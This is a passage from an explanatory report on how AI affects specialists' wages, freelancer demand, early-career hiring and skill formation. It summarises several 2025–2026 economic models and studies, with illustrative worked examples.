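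The count could also be far too low. Companies don't have to give a reason for layoffs, and some would rather not tell customers and remaining staff that they replaced people with software. More importantly, a company can use fewer people without laying anyone off, by not replacing those who leave or by sending less work to freelancers. The most exposed occupations in France now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year into permanent jobs. Goldman Sachs's layoff total would not include a similar drop in US hiring, even if AI caused all of it.

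## What happens to specialists' pay and to the training of new ones?

If AI lets a marketer review contracts, the marketer gains, but lawyers' skills become less scarce, which tends to lower their pay. Two economic models suggest that AI will narrow pay gaps, though by different amounts. AI may also reduce the number of specialists in the long run, because it is taking over routine work that beginners used to learn from.

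### When AI makes a task easier

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) adds a third possibility, simplification, to automation and augmentation. Simplification lowers the skill a task requires, so it helps less skilled workers most, whereas augmentation in their model helps everyone equally.

Their model rates skills and tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. If a worker's skill is $g$ points below what a task requires, their productivity at the task is multiplied by

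$$e^{-0.044\,g^2}$$

so being one point short costs about 4 percent, two points 16 percent and three points 33 percent. Suppose a marketer is three points short of what contract review requires, and AI lowers the requirement by one point. The marketer's productivity rises by about a quarter. A lawyer who already met the requirement gains nothing from simplification.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model using a national survey that followed Americans' careers until 2022. The participants had taken aptitude tests when they were young. Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate the skills that 19,530 O\*NET tasks require, then used people's test scores, jobs and wages to estimate how much it costs to lack a skill.

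Language models also supplied the assumptions about AI under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25 percent of their time on average, can do 22 percent of tasks by itself, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one point. Under these assumptions, the model predicts that average wages will rise by 28 percent, with the largest gains for low earners and almost none for the top 1 percent. The 90–10 ratio, which compares a wage near the top with one near the bottom, falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent if progress is slow and 33 percent if it is rapid.

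Simplification causes nearly all of the fall in inequality. With only augmentation and automation, inequality would rise slightly. So in this version, highly paid specialists mostly keep their income but lose their lead over other workers.

The result is less favorable to them once the model includes the cost of adopting AI, such as training and reorganization. The 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent, so some people's wages must fall, probably mostly those of higher earners. Althoff and Reichardt estimated these costs from data on AI use in 2024, and adoption has probably become easier since.

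Job advertisements provide some evidence that simplification is happening. Since 2022, they have used less specialist vocabulary in occupations where the model predicts more simplification. But employers also use AI to write advertisements, which may make the wording more generic.

The model probably overstates how easily people can move into specialist work. It represents ability with five broad skills (manual, math, social, technical and verbal), so a marketer who reads and writes well can look nearly qualified for legal work without knowing any law. It also leaves out unemployment, so a worker who loses one job always has another.

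### Two lawyers with the same pay

AI can also affect two specialists in the same occupation very differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who are better at some of their tasks than at others. When a machine takes over one task, pay depends more on how good the worker is at the rest. The change in the logarithm of a worker's wage is

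$$\Delta w = \Delta\mu + a\,(\bar{s} - s^*)$$

where $a$ is the share of time the automated task used to take, $s^*$ is the worker's skill at it, and $\bar{s}$ is the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by time. The term $\Delta\mu$ is a change that everyone in the occupation shares, such as a gain from cheaper production.

Suppose two lawyers spend 40 percent of their time reviewing documents and 60 percent advising clients. The table uses invented numbers and gives skill on a logarithmic scale. A skill of 0 matches a reference lawyer who earns $50 an hour, and a skill of 0.5 means being about 65 percent more productive than that lawyer.

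| | Skill at reviewing | Skill at advising | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after AI takes over reviewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First lawyer | 0.6 | 0.1 | $67 | $55 |
| Second lawyer | 0 | 0.5 | $67 | $82 |

The first lawyer's pay falls 18 percent and the second's rises 22 percent, although they had the same job, pay and exposure to AI. If higher productivity also raised everyone's pay in the occupation by 10 percent, the first lawyer would still earn less than before.

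Freund and Mann grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 kinds and estimated people's skill at each kind from their wages and choice of occupation. If someone has worked both as a software engineer and as an economist, for example, their wage as an engineer is some evidence of how well they code, and their wage as an economist then helps to show how well they write. They assume that AI mainly automates information-processing tasks.

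In the 2026 version of the model, which lets prices adjust, Freund and Mann find that moderate exposure to AI raises workers' wages on average and high exposure lowers them. The largest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose are often stuck, because the other jobs they would probably take now pay them less too. People whom the automated task had kept out of these occupations can gain by moving into them.

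Low earners gain somewhat more than high earners in this model, but inequality falls far less than Althoff and Reichardt predict, probably because the model doesn't include simplification. Cases like the marketer with an AI tool are therefore central to the disagreement. Pay gaps change little if AI mainly takes over whole tasks, but could shrink a lot if it mainly lets less skilled people do them.

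The models also differ on which specialists are likely to lose out. Freund and Mann predict that social skills will become more valuable and analytical skills less so, which would help the second lawyer. Althoff and Reichardt expect the returns to both verbal and social skills to fall, and law is among the college majors that lose value relative to others. Their model allows AI to make dealing with people easier, whereas Freund and Mann assume that humans will still do most of that work.

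### What clients look for in a freelancer

Freelance markets can show changes in demand early, because clients hire for one project at a time. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether skill still raises pay. It covers 49,610 freelancers on Upwork who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang predicted how many contracts each freelancer would get per quarter from four kinds of information: the freelancer's self-description, education and work history, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. They turned the text into embeddings so they didn't have to decide in advance which skills or degrees mattered. They fitted the model with every combination of the four and averaged how much each one added to the prediction.

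Finally, they compared how more and less exposed kinds of work changed after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the difference between translation, the most exposed work, and work with no exposure.

| Measure | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Demand linked to skills, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
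| Demand linked to price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead in demand of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead in demand of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% | −7.9% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is making labor more of a commodity. Clients seem to expect similar results from different freelancers, so they care less about credentials and more about price.

The second and third rows are weaker evidence for this than they look. The four kinds of information have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls by 7 percent, they must fall by about that much in total. Only the way the fall is divided among them is informative. The last two rows are a better test because they compare freelancers within the same kind of work. The shift toward cheaper freelancers could be due to chance over the whole period, but it is clearer in the last year.

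The study also counts contracts rather than earnings, so a translator who now does fewer but larger projects would seem to be doing worse. Apart from reputation, the information about freelancers comes from their profiles in March 2026, which may differ from what clients saw in 2021. Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing.

Earlier studies of freelancers are partly consistent with this. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after new AI tools came out in 2022, with larger losses among experienced freelancers. A study of 312,143 freelancers, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that total contracts and earnings on a platform held steady while many newcomers joined and the skill gap narrowed. This is close to what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb predict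 when AI opens skilled work to non-specialists.

The effects also depend on the kind of work. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Ordinary employees may be better protected than freelancers, because their jobs are more often strong bundles, which are hard to split into separate projects.

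### Fewer openings for beginners

Lower pay would make becoming a specialist less attractive, but there may be fewer openings anyway. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that firms that adopted an AI coding assistant hired fewer early-career software engineers from outside, but didn't let more people go or cut internal transfers. Their hiring for other junior technical roles didn't clearly change. They changed which skills they asked for in experienced workers, but not how many they hired.

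Adopters were already growing faster than other firms, which could hide a fall in hiring in this kind of study. Even if large adopters do hire fewer juniors, junior employment may not fall overall, since the people they turn down may find work at smaller firms or in other technical jobs. The total effect could also be worse than the effect at adopters, if they take business from competitors who then hire less.

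Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of résumés found that firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. These results fit the employment gap for young workers in the US, which also comes from reduced hiring.

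Most firms don't expect AI to change their hiring over the next two years, according to a survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). But 31.3 percent expect to hire fewer entry-level workers, and only 5.5 percent expect to hire more. Among large firms in the information economy, 43 percent expect to hire fewer.

A cut in junior hiring takes years to reduce the number of specialists. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experienced members who each work at that level for 25 years, so 40 retire every year. If half of all beginners reach that level after eight years, employers need to hire 80 beginners a year to replace the retirees. If they hire 22 percent fewer, the number of experienced members doesn't change for eight years. After that, about 31 newcomers a year replace 40 retirees, and their number gradually falls to 780.

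If AI can check most of its own work by then, 780 specialists may be more than enough. Otherwise, employers will discover a shortage that will take another eight years to fix.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, people learn by doing tasks somewhat above their current skill. Simplification leaves fewer such tasks, so average skills fall, especially verbal and technical ones. Individual employers have little reason to prevent this. The firms in the model assign tasks to maximize current earnings and ignore what workers learn. Real employers do train people, but one that pays to train a beginner may lose that worker to a competitor.

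### Whether people learn when AI helps

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials that randomly gave some people access to AI and then tested what they could do without it:

| Participants | Later result without AI, compared with people who hadn't had it | Who learned more among those with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
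| Professional software engineers learning a new programming library | 17% lower quiz score | Those who stayed engaged instead of delegating |
| 211 people in a supervised trial | 0.27 standard deviations higher | Those who asked for explanations |
| 117 people writing essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained | Not reported |
| 1,222 people across several trials | About 0.42 standard deviations lower | Those who asked for hints instead of solutions |

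The average effects on learning differ in direction, so using AI doesn't necessarily stop people from learning. Delegating didn't always save time either, as the software engineers who had AI didn't finish significantly faster than those without it.

In three of the four rows, people learned more when AI explained something or gave a hint than when it did the task. In the supervised trial, most of the average gain remained a week later, but people who had used AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had AI.

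This pattern is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the averages because participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about the software engineers, and adds that such trials don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also describes research on a more worrying possibility for future checkers. People did better while AI helped them, but over several weeks they became less accurate on new items they judged just after using it.

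Differences in practice time also complicate comparisons of learning with and without AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Immediately afterward, 85 percent of those without AI could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 48 percent of those with it. But the students without AI had also spent an average of 24 minutes on the assessment, compared with 16 minutes for those with it. Some of the difference in recall may come from this extra time, and a student with AI who spent another eight minutes studying its code might have caught up.

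An employer could also misjudge how much a beginner has learned. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better with AI than they later did without it. In the later test, those who had asked AI for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who find puzzles hard are probably more likely to ask for help, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

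### Using AI to train specialists

AI can explain a mistake at any hour, while senior colleagues are often too busy, but whether beginners benefit may depend on the tool's design. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people learning to program to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, or the paper's own system, in which they also wrote, ran and debugged code. People using the paper's system improved most, regardless of how much they knew at the start. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the result is only a promising sign, but random assignment meant that learners' enthusiasm didn't determine which kind of help they got.

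Employers will also need to find out who has learned, because two programmers can produce the same work with AI when only one of them has gained the skill (Yao 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*). Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where people can use AI freely, and linked them to international contests that ban it. The results suggest that people who use AI alongside practice are more likely to qualify for these contests than people who use it instead of practice. Yao only observed what people did, so other differences between the two groups may matter too. Still, a supervised test without AI seems a sensible way to choose the people who will later check AI's work.

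At the company with the ten contracts, a trainee lawyer might once have learned by reviewing the eight routine ones. The company could still have the trainee review two of them each week without help, then have AI explain what the trainee missed. At two hours per contract, this would take four hours a week, and the marketer could do the same reviews more cheaply. The company would therefore have to pay extra for practice that trainees used to get from work it needed done anyway.
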